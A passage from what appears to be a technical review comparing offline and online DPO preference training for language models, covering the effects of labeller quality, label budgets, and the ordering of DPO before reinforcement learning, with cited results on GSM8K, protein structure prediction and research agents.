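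Their finding also seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' result that high-quality pairs hardly helped. The difference may be due to how far the responses were from the starting policy, since Tang and colleagues' best offline data stayed close to it. A developer who uses a stronger model to write the preferred responses may improve their quality but move them further from the starting policy.

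Pan, Cai and colleagues also study a variant of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. They show that it essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, because pushing down random samples from the policy has no effect on average. If a policy gives A 80% probability and B 20%, sampling A pushes A's logit down by 0.2 and sampling B pushes it up by 0.8. Weighted by how often each occurs, these changes cancel, leaving only the push on the chosen response, which is the supervised gradient.

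Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this result for a loss that gives every pair the same weight. With DPO, the weights differ between pairs, so the cancellation is only approximate. The result does not apply to ordinary online DPO, where both responses come from the policy and the label determines which one's probability to raise.

### When fresh samples do not help

The usefulness of fresh samples depends on how well they are labelled. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a half-billion-parameter model to label pairs for a 3-billion-parameter one, and its DPO variant did consistently better offline than online. The paper attributes this to the labeller's training data, which resembled the offline responses but not those the larger model generated.

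When labels are accurate but expensive, the benefit of fresh samples depends on how many labels the developer can get. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, scoring each prediction from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a target. With 100 scored predictions, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 for every number of scored predictions tested. These results are averages over five runs on a single protein.

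The policy must also be able to produce good responses. Li suggests this is why GRPO led on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but not at half a billion. The larger model solved enough problems for its own solutions to be useful training data.

### DPO before or instead of reinforcement learning

Developers can use offline and online methods in sequence. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, describes recipes that start with offline DPO and continue with PPO or another reinforcement learning method. Swamy and colleagues found that a round of online training improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, which gives some support to this order. They also observe that the developers of the most capable models almost always use a reward model and online reinforcement learning.

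Offline DPO remains attractive when sampling takes a lot of resources, as it does in online reinforcement learning on long research tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to train an agent for these tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent attempts each task several times and a stronger language model scores the attempts. DPO then trains the agent on about 21,000 pairs of these attempts, and the agent generates no new ones during this training. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for such agents, since the policy can keep learning while long attempts are still running.
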